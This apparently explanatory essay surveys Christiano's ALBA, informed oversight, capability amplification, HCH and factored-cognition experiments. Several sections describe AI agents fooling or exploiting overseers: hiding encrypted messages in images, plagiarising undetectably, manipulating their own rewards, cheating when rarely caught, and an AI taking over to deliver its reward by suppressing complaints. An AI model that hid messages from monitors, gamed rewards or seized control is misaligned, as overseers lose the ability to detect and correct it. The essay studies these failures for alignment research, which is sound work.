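In the first round, A1 learns to answer questions about a single page, such as whether the page reports any kidney patients who got worse. Ines checks one answer in a hundred against the page, which takes her a few minutes, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The throttle keeps A1 a little worse than Ines at this work, but A1 is far quicker. The developers then give A1 a notebook and 100 calls. It uses 80 calls to read the pages one at a time and write a line about each, and the other 20 to merge the lines into a verdict. This arrangement, called B1, finds that eleven kidney patients left the trial early, which a reader can discover only by comparing two tables thirty pages apart.

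In the second round, A2 learns to judge a whole dossier in one step. It proposes a verdict, and occasionally B1 works through the same dossier with its 100 calls and scores A2 by what it finds. Ines no longer takes part. Eventually A2 reaches roughly the same verdict in one call as B1 does in 100. The developers then build B2, which will score A3, by giving A2 a notebook and 100 calls of its own. B2 judges the dossiers of 80 related medicines and uses the remaining calls to work out whether the whole family harms the kidneys. Its report draws on the equivalent of 10,000 of A1's small judgments, none of which Ines has checked.

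In a version Christiano described in 2017, each B is a human expert who has an hour to think and can consult the latest A thousands of times.

### Two lemmas and an induction

To argue that the last system in the series is aligned, Christiano relied on two claims:

- *Bootstrapping lemma:* if an A is aligned, then the B that the developers build from it is aligned too, and more capable.
- *Oversight lemma:* if a B is aligned and more capable than the next A, then training that A on the B's rewards makes it aligned.

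"Bootstrapping" here refers only to building a B. The idea behind the bootstrapping lemma is that B1 consists of 100 calls to A1, so if A1 is trying to help in every call, the whole computation should be too. The idea behind the oversight lemma is that A2 can earn a high score only with an output B1 considers good, and A2 isn't clever enough to fool B1.

The argument then alternates between the two lemmas. Ines is aligned with her own interests and more capable than A1, so the oversight lemma implies that A1 is aligned. The bootstrapping lemma then implies that B1 is aligned too. B1 trains A2, and the argument repeats with B1 in Ines's place.

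The bootstrapping lemma makes B1 more capable than A1, but the oversight lemma requires it to be more capable than A2, which does not exist yet. A2 must therefore end up somewhere between the two:

ability of A1 < ability of A2 < ability of B1

The throttle keeps each new agent less capable than the amplified system that scores its work. Suppose A1 scores 1.0 on a scale of ability and amplification adds 30 per cent, so that B1 scores 1.3. The developers set the throttle so that A2 reaches 1.2. B2 then scores 1.56, and A3 can safely go up to 1.44. If the developers let A2 learn without a cap and it reached 2.0, B1 would be scoring the work of a much more capable system, and the induction would fail at that step.

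Both lemmas are informal claims rather than theorems. Christiano wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet formalised either one and that a complete formalisation might not be possible. He still thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50 per cent, that developers could eventually use the basic strategy to train systems that match the state of the art and do not work against their users. This estimate covered only systems that learn by trial and error without an explicit model of the world.

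### When the learner knows something its overseer missed

Christiano considered the oversight lemma the weakest step. Even if B1 is better than A2 at almost everything, A2 may notice something about its own answer that B1 missed.

Suppose the trial counted patients as recovered if they stopped answering letters, and the dossier discloses this in a footnote on page 61. B1 read page 61, but its one-line note left out the footnote. A2 has learned to notice such footnotes. B1 gives A2 a low score if it calls the medicine unsafe, because B1 finds no reason for that answer, and a high score if it calls the medicine safe. Training will gradually teach A2 to ignore such footnotes when it answers.

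Researchers call this the problem of *informed oversight*. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as jessicat (2016), gave an example in *Informed oversight* of a smart judge who can't easily check a weaker agent's work. The agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions, leaving a grid that can still be completed. It solves the whole puzzle and hands over a third of the squares. The judge is better at Sudoku and can produce other solutions, but most of them don't match those squares, so the judge can't easily tell whether the grid can be completed, while the agent knows it can because it has already solved the puzzle.

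*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a more worrying example, in which an AI draws pictures of cats and its overseer has to make sure that it is not passing messages to a third party. The AI can encrypt a message so that only the recipient can read it, then hide it in the faintest details of the image, which would look random anyway. However intelligent the overseer is, it has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages. The paper also describes an AI that writes novels, which might plagiarise without a human reader discovering it, even if the AI were much less intelligent than the reader.

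These examples matter a great deal for a scheme that relies on small steps. In each, the agent is already weaker than its judge, as the scheme requires. Limiting the agent's capability further would not help, because its advantage comes from having produced the work itself.

Christiano suggested training the agent to produce a report with each output to help the overseer evaluate it. An agent that writes novels, for example, would list the books it had borrowed from, so the overseer would only need to compare a few texts instead of searching all of literature. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what the report should contain in general. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not hidden messages, and an AI might misbehave in some other way that nobody has thought of.

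The agent also needs a reason to write an honest report. The developers can add a bonus for informative reports, but a report that exposes plagiarism lowers the novel's score. The agent may do better by leaving the plagiarism out of the report, or by sticking to work that is easy to explain. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders proposed that the overseer score the output before reading the report, and reward the report only for what is new in it. An agent that has found a way to plagiarise then does best to use it once and explain it, which earns both rewards. If the agent uses the same method again, the overseer will recognise it, and neither the novel nor the report will earn anything.

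Saunders listed several weaknesses of his proposal. The agent is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation, which makes it hard to train it to give good ones. The agent may also learn a trick well before it learns to explain it, and in the meantime it is misaligned and no one can tell. Some tricks may have no explanation that helps the overseer recognise the next case. The delay is especially problematic for ALBA, because the developers might build the next B from an agent that is still undetectably misaligned.

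In *Improbable Oversight*, Saunders also tried to work with an overseer that rarely catches forbidden actions. The penalty for a forbidden action grows as the chance of detecting it shrinks, a rule he took from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If cheating gains the agent 1 point and the overseer catches one case in 1,000, cheating loses points on average when the penalty is more than 1,000 points. But the agent has to learn this from experience. If the overseer also looks at only one output in a hundred, as Ines did, the agent will cheat about 100,000 times for each penalty it receives.

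Christiano later approached the problem from the overseer's side. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows about how good an output is, the agent can't exploit gaps in the overseer's knowledge. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he tried to define what it would mean for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. Being better informed in this sense would be enough to repair the oversight lemma, but it is a much stronger condition than being more capable.

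### How errors compound

The lemmas treat a system as either aligned or not, but a real system might behave well on nearly every input and badly on a few. ALBA uses each system's outputs to build the next.

Suppose A1 is wrong on 1 input in 10,000, B1 makes 100 calls to A1, and one bad call is enough to make B1's verdict wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n calls with an error rate of p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for B1. If A2 learns to reproduce B1's verdicts exactly, it is also wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and B2 makes 100 calls to A2.

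| System | Calls to the system below | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.01% |
| B1, and A2 as its copy | 100 | about 1% |
| B2, and A3 as its copy | 100 | about 63% |
| B3 | 100 | almost 100% |

As long as error rates are small, each round multiplies them by about 100, so two rounds are enough to turn an excellent system into one that is wrong more often than right. For the error rate to be 1 per cent after five rounds, A1 could make a mistake on no more than one in a trillion inputs. No pharmacist could train it to that standard, since Ines herself will make mistakes more often than that.

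The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. A computation can be designed to tolerate a bad call, for instance by asking several copies the same question. Christiano developed this idea later in 2016 as reliability amplification. Training on rewards also tolerates errors better than copying does. If B1 gives a random score 1 per cent of the time, the average score of any verdict shifts by at most 0.01. A2 will still learn to avoid verdicts that B1 usually scores much lower, and can become more reliable than its overseer.

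This averaging works only if B1's errors are random. If B1 misreads the same kind of footnote every time, A2 learns to misread it too, and asking several copies just repeats the mistake. Christiano acknowledged in 2017 that the chance of error might grow exponentially during the induction, and that the algorithm might need changes to prevent this.

Compounding also makes small steps less attractive. If each new A is 20 per cent more capable than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 26 rounds, while at 5 per cent it takes 95. The smaller steps make each act of oversight easier, but errors can compound over 69 more rounds. A developer benefits from smaller steps only if each step also requires fewer calls, or if each round removes errors at least as fast as it adds them.

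### Armstrong: aligned at what capacity?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought ALBA was good in practice but had a problem in principle. He argued in *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* (2017) that calling a system aligned makes no sense without specifying how capable it is. If so, the induction cannot carry alignment from a weak system to a strong one.

He imagined a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. Each A in the series learns r a little more exactly, and each B passes it on. Eventually one of the A's becomes powerful enough to take over and push the world into circumstances that nobody had considered, where r no longer matches human happiness. Its overseer fully agrees with what it does because they share an objective. For instance, r might reward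 a city's AI for receiving few complaints. An AI that can only answer letters will pursue r by solving people's problems, but once it has the power to run the post office, it could pursue the same goal by preventing complaints from being delivered.

Christiano replied that the objection fails if "aligned" means "trying its best to do what we want". If A hands r to its successor when people could plainly see that maximising r would harm them, A is already no longer trying to do what they want. He also meant the definition to cover every input, including exotic ones, but left open whether anyone could achieve this. He granted that his abstractions might not make sense and that this was a likely place for the whole approach to fail.

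One commenter doubted that people *could* plainly see the harm, which might become visible only after the effects had spread. Christiano pointed out that he didn't know what the other person really wanted even in everyday matters, but could still try to help. He gave the example of an ordinary image classifier or similar learner, which he said basically tries to do what he wants, though it is weak and may generalise catastrophically to situations it has not seen. Armstrong answered that this probably summed up his whole objection.

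Christiano considered catastrophic generalisation a general problem with machine learning. He argued that it can happen even when the reward function is correct, so researchers can work on it separately. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that ALBA would be needlessly complicated if nothing were wrong with the reward function.

Another commenter noted that each A is trained only to maximise its next reward. All its ability to plan comes from its overseer's judgment, so where that judgment is poor, the A should be merely incompetent. This is a good reply if the overseer in Armstrong's story is confused about everything unfamiliar. But an overseer could be excellent at predicting what an unfamiliar action will do and still be poor at judging whether people would welcome it. Its rewards would then train the next A to be good at achieving things people don't want.

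Christiano seems right that people can *define* alignment without mentioning capacity. Armstrong's example is a stronger objection to the evidence for alignment. The letter-answering AI would pass any test its developers could give it, but they would learn very little from those tests about how it would run the post office.

### Taylor: plausible, but hard to build on

Taylor's own assessment, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), was more sympathetic. She admired Christiano for "going for the throat" by producing an actual strategy for alignment rather than a list of questions, as other agendas had. She wrote that ALBA had significantly improved her understanding of the problem, but that it was seriously incomplete and difficult to make further theoretical progress on.

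Part of Taylor's criticism was about ALBA's scope. ALBA can produce an aligned counterpart only to a system that gets its abilities from learning, and a rival might get them another way. Her examples were an AI organised like a human brain, one that evolved in a large simulated world, and one that engineers had built on a better theory of reasoning. She also thought that learning depends on feedback, which is available for recognising objects but not for philosophy.

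Christiano agreed that AI had drivers other than learning, but he considered learning the dominant one, the most urgent and the hardest to make safe. He said that when he tried to analyse the alternatives, he got stuck on learning there too. His bet on learning has held up well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a very large predictor on a very large body of data and then drawing out what it has learned.

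Taylor's other criticism was that the argument for ALBA relies on several plausible claims: that amplification works, that informed oversight works, and that a team of testers can find the inputs on which a system fails. A researcher can find these claims plausible without knowing how to prove them. Analysing amplification or oversight formally would require a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and no existing model fitted. She attributed much of the difficulty to the fact that ALBA aligns systems that learn, while amplification makes sense for systems that deliberate.

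Christiano thought he could do without such a model. He expected to end up with plausible empirical assumptions and very good evidence for them, not a formal proof. A commenter asked how evidence could be good enough when the system contains a learned component that nobody understands. Christiano asked whether he would need a philosophical theory of toaster design before using a toaster that he had watched a less capable engineer build. The commenter replied that people have plenty of experience with toasters, and that an AI surrounded by other superintelligent AIs would need much stronger assurances, because those AIs could exploit mistakes that no one exploits today.

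Christiano's conditions were that he had watched the engineer work and that the engineer was less capable than he was "in every respect". These are close to the conditions of the oversight lemma. An overseer in ALBA is also meant to be more capable than the agent, but it sees only the finished output, which makes informed oversight hard.

### The throttle

ALBA lets developers control the gradual pace that Christiano had taken for granted in 2014. It requires that they be able to cap the ability of the system in training and raise the cap as slowly as they like, and that the system's ability rise continuously with the cap. These conditions all concern step size, and the induction does not depend on takeoff speed.

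The third condition makes training more expensive if the developers train every A from scratch. Christiano calculated in 2017 that the earlier ones add only 25 per cent to the cost of the last one if each A takes a fifth as long to train as its successor. But a successor that needs five times as much training is unlikely to be only slightly more capable. If each A takes 80 per cent as long as the next, the earlier ones together cost four times as much as the last one, and a competitor who skips them could train an equally capable system for a fifth of the money.

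Christiano therefore expected that a practical version would train a single agent continuously, with the agent helping to define its own rewards. This saves most of the resources needed to train separate agents, but if the agent learns to manipulate its rewards, the manipulated rewards will encourage more manipulation. Developers can guard against this by sometimes having an old copy of the agent do the scoring, or by having the human work alone. Developers who train separate agents can make sure that ability rises gradually, but Christiano wrote that it was not straightforward to do anything similar with a single agent.

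Developers of current language models have something like a dial. Pachocki reports that OpenAI has for years tracked its models by *log-perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It falls during the first and longest stage of training, which a developer can stop at any point. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, models acquired transformative abilities in mathematics and computer security.

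It is much less clear that ability rises continuously with this dial. OpenAI stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to produce one groundbreaking result after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Mint's *Explained* (2026) reports his warning that as models approach the limit of what anyone can predict, smaller improvements in the number will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

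A model's ability can also rise a great deal while its log-perplexity hardly changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A developer relying on a log-perplexity cap would not have caught this progress. The developer could also cap other things, such as the length of the reasoning or the amount of later training, but would have to set all the caps together and find out by experiment what each combination allows.

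Even a perfect dial of this kind would control only average ability, and the oversight lemma can fail on a single skill. Christiano wrote in 2017 that he pictured ability as a vertical scale for convenience, but that if two systems were chosen at random, usually neither would be better at everything. A2 might be much less capable than B1 overall and still be better at hiding a message in a picture of a cat. To keep every dangerous skill below the overseer's level, the developers would need to measure each one during training, including skills that no earlier system had.

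In ALBA the developer alone sets the pace, but developers can go as slowly as they like only if their competitors let them. Pachocki's essay proposes that the leading companies agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better, with further limits to follow.

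## Capability amplification as a problem of its own, 2016

The argument for ALBA assumed that a slow system built from many calls to a fast one would be more capable than the fast one. In *Capability amplification*, a post of 2 October 2016, Christiano treated this step as a separate research problem. Given a policy A, meaning any rule that turns inputs into outputs, the task is to use A to implement a better policy, which he wrote A⁺. The process may run any number of copies of A and let them exchange messages, and people may help using whatever tools they have. It may also be very slow. Christiano allowed A⁺ a day where A takes a second, which is enough time for 86,400 calls to A in sequence and far more in parallel.

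In his example, A answers questions, and a person has twenty seconds to improve on it. Asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, A can't answer. The person asks how to measure solubility, and A replies that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre. A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A could supply both numbers but had not used them to answer the original question.

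Christiano ranked one policy at least as high as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise in practice. This ranking covers motives as well as ability, since nobody would be happier with a brilliant policy that worked against them. He cared about capability amplification because he thought it was the most plausible way to define what a powerful AI should do. Fully stating what people want from such an AI would be a massive project, but nobody would have to describe the final policy in advance if they had a procedure that turns any policy into a slightly better one.

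He expected this to be easier than building a good AI from nothing, because the process starts with a policy that is already nearly good enough and may use it very inefficiently. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later commented that starting with a weak policy does not help much by itself. If people could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, they could start with a neural network with random settings and repeat the process. Shah thought the extra time and computing power mattered more, as did starting from something as capable as a person.

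### Reachability

To measure how far amplification can go, Christiano defined *reachability*. Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that developers can run quickly, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. A policy C is reachable from A if

- A⁺ is at least as good as C, or
- some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

A chain of fast policies leads from A to C, and each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before it. Every policy in the chain has to be fast because A⁺ takes a day to answer, and a process that called A⁺ a thousand times in a row would take almost three years. In ALBA, developers get each new fast policy by having the slow system train it.

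As a toy example, suppose the person running the process can add but not multiply, and A₁ can multiply only single digits. To find 47 × 36, the person asks A₁ for 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6, appends the zeros, and adds 1,200, 240, 210 and 42 to get 1,692. So A₁⁺ can multiply two-digit numbers, and a fast policy A₂ that does the same is reachable. With A₂, the person can split three-digit numbers in the same way, and this continues as long as a fast enough network can represent the next policy.

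Shah pointed out that the ranking is only partial, because each of two policies may be better than the other at something. Read loosely, "no better than" would admit a policy that is worse than A⁺ at chemistry but better at deception. To exclude such cases, Shah suggested requiring that the amplification of each policy be at least as good as the next policy. Another commenter, Chris Leong, noted that the best route may run through a policy that looks unpromising, since a policy that answers fewer questions than another might be better at splitting them up, and so amplify into something stronger. Leong saw no tractable way to identify such policies, so a target can be reachable in Christiano's sense even though nobody knows how to reach it.

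### Obstructions

An *obstruction* divides the fast policies into a lower and an upper part, such that amplification never turns a policy from the lower part into one at least as good as any policy in the upper part. If a policy is unreachable, some obstruction accounts for it. Christiano wanted the research to produce both a method of amplification that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that the method can reach no more.

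His example, in an appendix, uses a random function f. A separate coin toss decides whether f is 0 or 1 for each string of 0s and 1s, so the values f(0), f(1), f(00) and so on follow no pattern. Suppose A knows f for every string of up to N digits, and no participant can look f up anywhere else. The aim is to produce an A⁺ that knows f for strings of N + 1 digits.

When N = 2, A knows the results for all six strings of one or two digits, but it can't infer the eight tosses for three-digit strings from them. A million copies of A working for a day have no more information than one copy, so they can only guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. Amplification therefore can't increase the length up to which a policy knows f, which makes that length an obstruction. A fast policy that knows f for three digits exists, since it only has to store eight more results, but no chain leads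 from A to it. Multiplication is different because the answers for long numbers follow from the answers for shorter ones.

Developers cannot get past a gap in the chain of policies by moving more slowly or taking smaller steps. In ALBA, developers who were worried about the next step could train a weaker successor. But a policy that knows everything A knows, plus the value of f for one more three-digit string, is about as small an improvement as there could be, and it is already out of reach because A⁺ would get the extra string right only half the time. The October post's only requirement is that each policy be no better than the amplification of the one before it, so spending ten years on each policy instead of six hours would not help.

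Few real tasks are as patternless as coin tosses, but people know many things they can't derive from simpler answers, such as whether a sentence sounds natural in their own language. A developer can train a network on millions of natural sentences to make the same judgment, but the network then learns it from the data rather than from an overseer who could check it.

### HCH and the relativity textbook

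Christiano also worked out what happens when amplification is repeated indefinitely. H stands for what a person does in a day with ordinary tools, and the series starts from the empty policy ∅, which never outputs anything. Then ∅⁺ is one person working alone for a day, and ∅⁺⁺ is a person who can put questions to others working alone for a day. In the next round, those helpers have helpers of their own. Every policy in the series is a simple arrangement of copies of H, although the number of copies grows exponentially. Under some mild technical assumptions, the series approaches a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification does not change. Christiano described Ω as very similar to HCH.

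Christiano had defined HCH in January, in *Humans Consulting HCH*. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. (Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym.) Christiano thought this was the best available precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had many problems. Nobody could build it, but a real system might replace the perfect copies with a learned prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same system. He guessed that such a predictor would probably be less capable than the learning algorithm inside it, but that a version trained by reinforcement learning would probably be as capable.

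Richard Kennaway, a reader, asked how HCH could ever produce an answer. If Hugh hands every question to the machine, so does every copy of Hugh, and nobody does any work. Another reader replied that some strategies fail in this way but others don't. To prove a theorem, Hugh might ask for three smaller results that would make the proof easy. The copy who gets the first of these asks for three even smaller ones, and so on, until the questions are easy enough to answer unaided.

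Another problem is that more than one machine can fit the definition. Suppose the machine always returns a message that brainwashes Hugh into returning the same message. The machine then answers as Hugh would, so it fits the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when questions can lead to further questions without end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

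Anything Ω can't do is unreachable, so the limits of Ω are a good place to look for obstructions. Christiano's test was to have it write a very good textbook on general relativity, where H is a person who has one day and has never encountered calculus. The natural approach needs at least one copy of H to understand the theory, but a day may not be long enough for that, whatever the person reads, and the copy is gone when the day ends. The understanding would then have to be spread across a great many copies, and Christiano thought it sounded hard for them to write a correct explanation together when none of them understood the theory.

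Two years later a reader asked Christiano about the hardest problem a limited version could solve, with ten levels of people, each working for one day and asking ten questions of the level below. Such a tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion, doing about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level. The exchange stops there, but an actual amplification procedure would have to describe those days.

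### Unreliable copies and bad arguments

Later in October 2016, Christiano posed two companion problems. One is *reliability amplification*, the problem of turning a policy that usually behaves well into one that fails much less often. Solving it is meant to stop errors from compounding as they can in ALBA.

Christiano proposed a vote in which three copies of the policy talk for a while, each suggests an action, and they choose the suggestion most of them approve. If good copies can always recognise each other's suggestions as good, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three are bad. With an error rate of ε, the chance of that is 3ε² − 2ε³. Suppose amplification then combines ten such decisions, and one bad decision spoils the result.

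| Error rate at the start | After the vote | After ten such decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 25% |

The two steps make a policy with a 1 per cent failure rate both stronger and more reliable, but they make one with a 10 per cent failure rate worse. The break-even point is about 3.5 per cent, so voting only protects a policy that is already fairly reliable.

Even this is a best case. Taking the majority works for a calculation run three times because there is one right answer, but three advisers may each have a good plan and no way to agree on one. Christiano imagined a policy that picks at random from 99 good answers and 1 bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other, the error rate stays at 1 per cent. The copies also have to be about equally able, or a single bad one could outwit the other two.

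Voting does not help when every copy fails on the same input. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined a clever argument that would persuade every copy of himself who read it to sabotage the group. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining such copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. He proposed showing each copy so little of the input at a time that an attacker would struggle to fit a harmful argument into what that copy sees.

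*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* works out the drawbacks of this approach. Christiano had guessed that an overseer who might receive any of 10⁸ different inputs would probably be safe, and one who might receive any of 10³⁰ would probably not be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is the difference between reading two words at a time and reading about seven. A thousand people who spent a minute on each could get through 10⁸ inputs in under a year of full-time work, so developers have some hope of making sure that none of them is an attack. But a lookup table could replace an overseer this limited. The overseer can't translate a sentence by intuition, because it sees only two words at a time. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would then learn from that, which is very different from learning to reason as people do. Christiano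 conceded that such an overseer would translate worse than a person, but hoped it could make safe use of human translators. His remedy for attacks therefore makes capability amplification harder, because it requires people to split every task into much smaller pieces.

### People working in isolated pieces

Christiano called capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems and thought it unlikely to be a good direction for machine-learning researchers, though it might suit people with a philosophical bent. One later reader was very surprised by this assessment, because the rest of his programme seemed to depend on amplification. For the time being, Christiano suggested studying the problem with people, by finding out how to organise many people who can each think for an hour into something much stronger. The obstruction that interested him most was a concept slightly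 too complicated for any one of them to understand. By October 2018 he had joined in machine-learning experiments on amplification himself.

Researchers call the general idea *factored cognition*, which means solving a hard mental task by splitting it into parts that people can do without knowing the whole. Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, devised a simple way to try it, and 103 volunteers took part between September and November 2018. They worked on programming puzzles that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each volunteer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had never seen the puzzle. They started 40 puzzles and spent a total of 48 hours on them, but solved only four.

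Some players used up their ten minutes reading ten pages of notes. Others found a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, and could finish it without understanding the rest. On one puzzle, 41 people in a row failed to find a mistake in a single line of code. The organisers didn't measure how the same people would have done alone, and practised teams might well do better. The experiment also tested whether people can pass a task from one to the next, whereas HCH requires them to divide it into a tree of subtasks.

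Ought (2020), a research organisation set up to study factored cognition, tested arguments structured as trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument but not the review. The researchers accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step. They analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments.

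| What the judges had to go on | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

The judges did better than rejecting every claim, which would have been correct 51 per cent of the time. But the difference between 65 and 69 per cent is about two arguments, and Ought didn't treat it as established. The researchers also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, separately for each row. With other rules, accuracy on the deepest arguments fell to 59 or 55 per cent, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

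The mistakes are more instructive than the scores. One expert claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists and quoted the review calling them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review because one of the group had finished college and other hints were scattered through the text. But the second expert could reply only with short quotations, and none was enough to show this. Another review praised a film by describing at length what its heroine puts up with, but never said outright that the film was good. Both cases are small versions of the relativity textbook problem, since no single passage contains what the whole text conveys.

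Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, and that people could eventually use them to judge claims about whole collections of books. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, returned to the subject some years later in a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Dai thought the results were inconclusive and could find no later ones. Tasks that people can split up are easy to find, such as assembly-line work, but the experiments had not gone far enough to show whether there are important tasks that people can't split up.

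### Language models working in pieces

Developers now routinely split tasks among language models. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists factored cognition among the standard strategies for programs that write code. It finds that the most popular strategy is *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step in one reply. This divides the reasoning into steps but doesn't isolate them from each other, because the model sees the whole problem throughout.

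*Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several such methods on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. A model got 33.1 per cent right when it answered straight away and 93.2 per cent when it wrote out its steps first (chain of thought). When it drew up a plan and carried out each part in a separate call, it got 92.3 per cent, using about five calls and six times as much text. The lack of improvement over chain of thought is weak evidence against amplification, because a score of 93 per cent leaves little to improve. The result isn't evidence for isolated work either, because each call included the original question along with its own part.

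The evidence on reliability is better. According to *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a system called MAKER completed more than a million language-model steps without an error by voting across independent samples. A program could check each of MAKER's steps with certainty, but even a poor checker is useful if it approves good work more often than bad and its mistakes are independent. If 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. However, copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, and this problem led Christiano to treat security separately from reliability.

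*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports the most direct comparison of weak and strong models. Its nine models ranged from one with 494 million parameters, small enough to run locally, to one of the strongest available. Once the researchers split the tasks up, all nine models got identical scores on the parts, and a small model did the work for about a tenth of the cost. The stronger models still did better on the one task that didn't split.

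The result is less favourable to amplification than it looks. The researchers worked out how to split the task themselves and used ordinary code for every part it could handle, so the small model had little left to get wrong. Christiano's A⁺ would also have to work out the split, including for tasks that nobody has yet divided. For the task that didn't split, only a stronger model helped, which is what amplification is supposed to produce.

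## Iterated distillation and amplification: the AlphaGo Zero comparison and Yudkowsky's objections, 2017–2018

In October 2017, a year after Christiano set out capability amplification as an open problem, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used a very similar training loop. It began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The next day, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called the program a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy.

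### Search as amplification

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs, p and v. For any board position, p gives each possible move a probability, and v forecasts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network can pick a move by itself almost instantly, but it plays far better with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. During training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 of these trials per move, in about 0.4 seconds. Each trial favours moves that have led to good positions so far, along with moves that p rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The trial stops at a position that is new to the search, and v estimates who is winning there.

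Suppose p gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The search tries the first move, discovers that it loses a group of stones six moves later, and turns to the second. By the end it has spent 400 trials on the first move, 1,120 on the second and 80 on the third. Training then shifts p toward 25, 70 and 5 per cent, so that next time the network will favour the second move without having to search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), write the quantity that training minimises as

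(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 otherwise, and π(a) is the share of trials that the search spent on move a. The first part is smallest when v forecasts the result correctly, and the second when p matches the search.

A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. In Christiano's terms, the search amplifies the network and training distils the search. The loop reaches a fixed point if the network comes to predict exactly what the search will choose.

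AlphaGo Zero was still far from that point after 40 days of training. With five seconds of search per move, it had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. At those ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. In Christiano's scheme, the fast system people would use corresponds to the network alone, so it too may be much weaker than the slow system that trained it.

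### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London had independently arrived at the same loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls the search the *expert*, the network the *apprentice*, and the method *Expert Iteration*. They compare it to how people learn a game, where slow study of positions improves a player's intuition, and better intuition makes the next round of study more productive.

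They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. First they trained a network to copy an ordinary tree search, until it won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the original, whereas the original with twice as many trials won only 56 per cent. After many more rounds, the system won 75.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with each side running 10,000 trials per move. The fast apprentices from late in training also comfortably beat the slower experts that had taught them earlier on.

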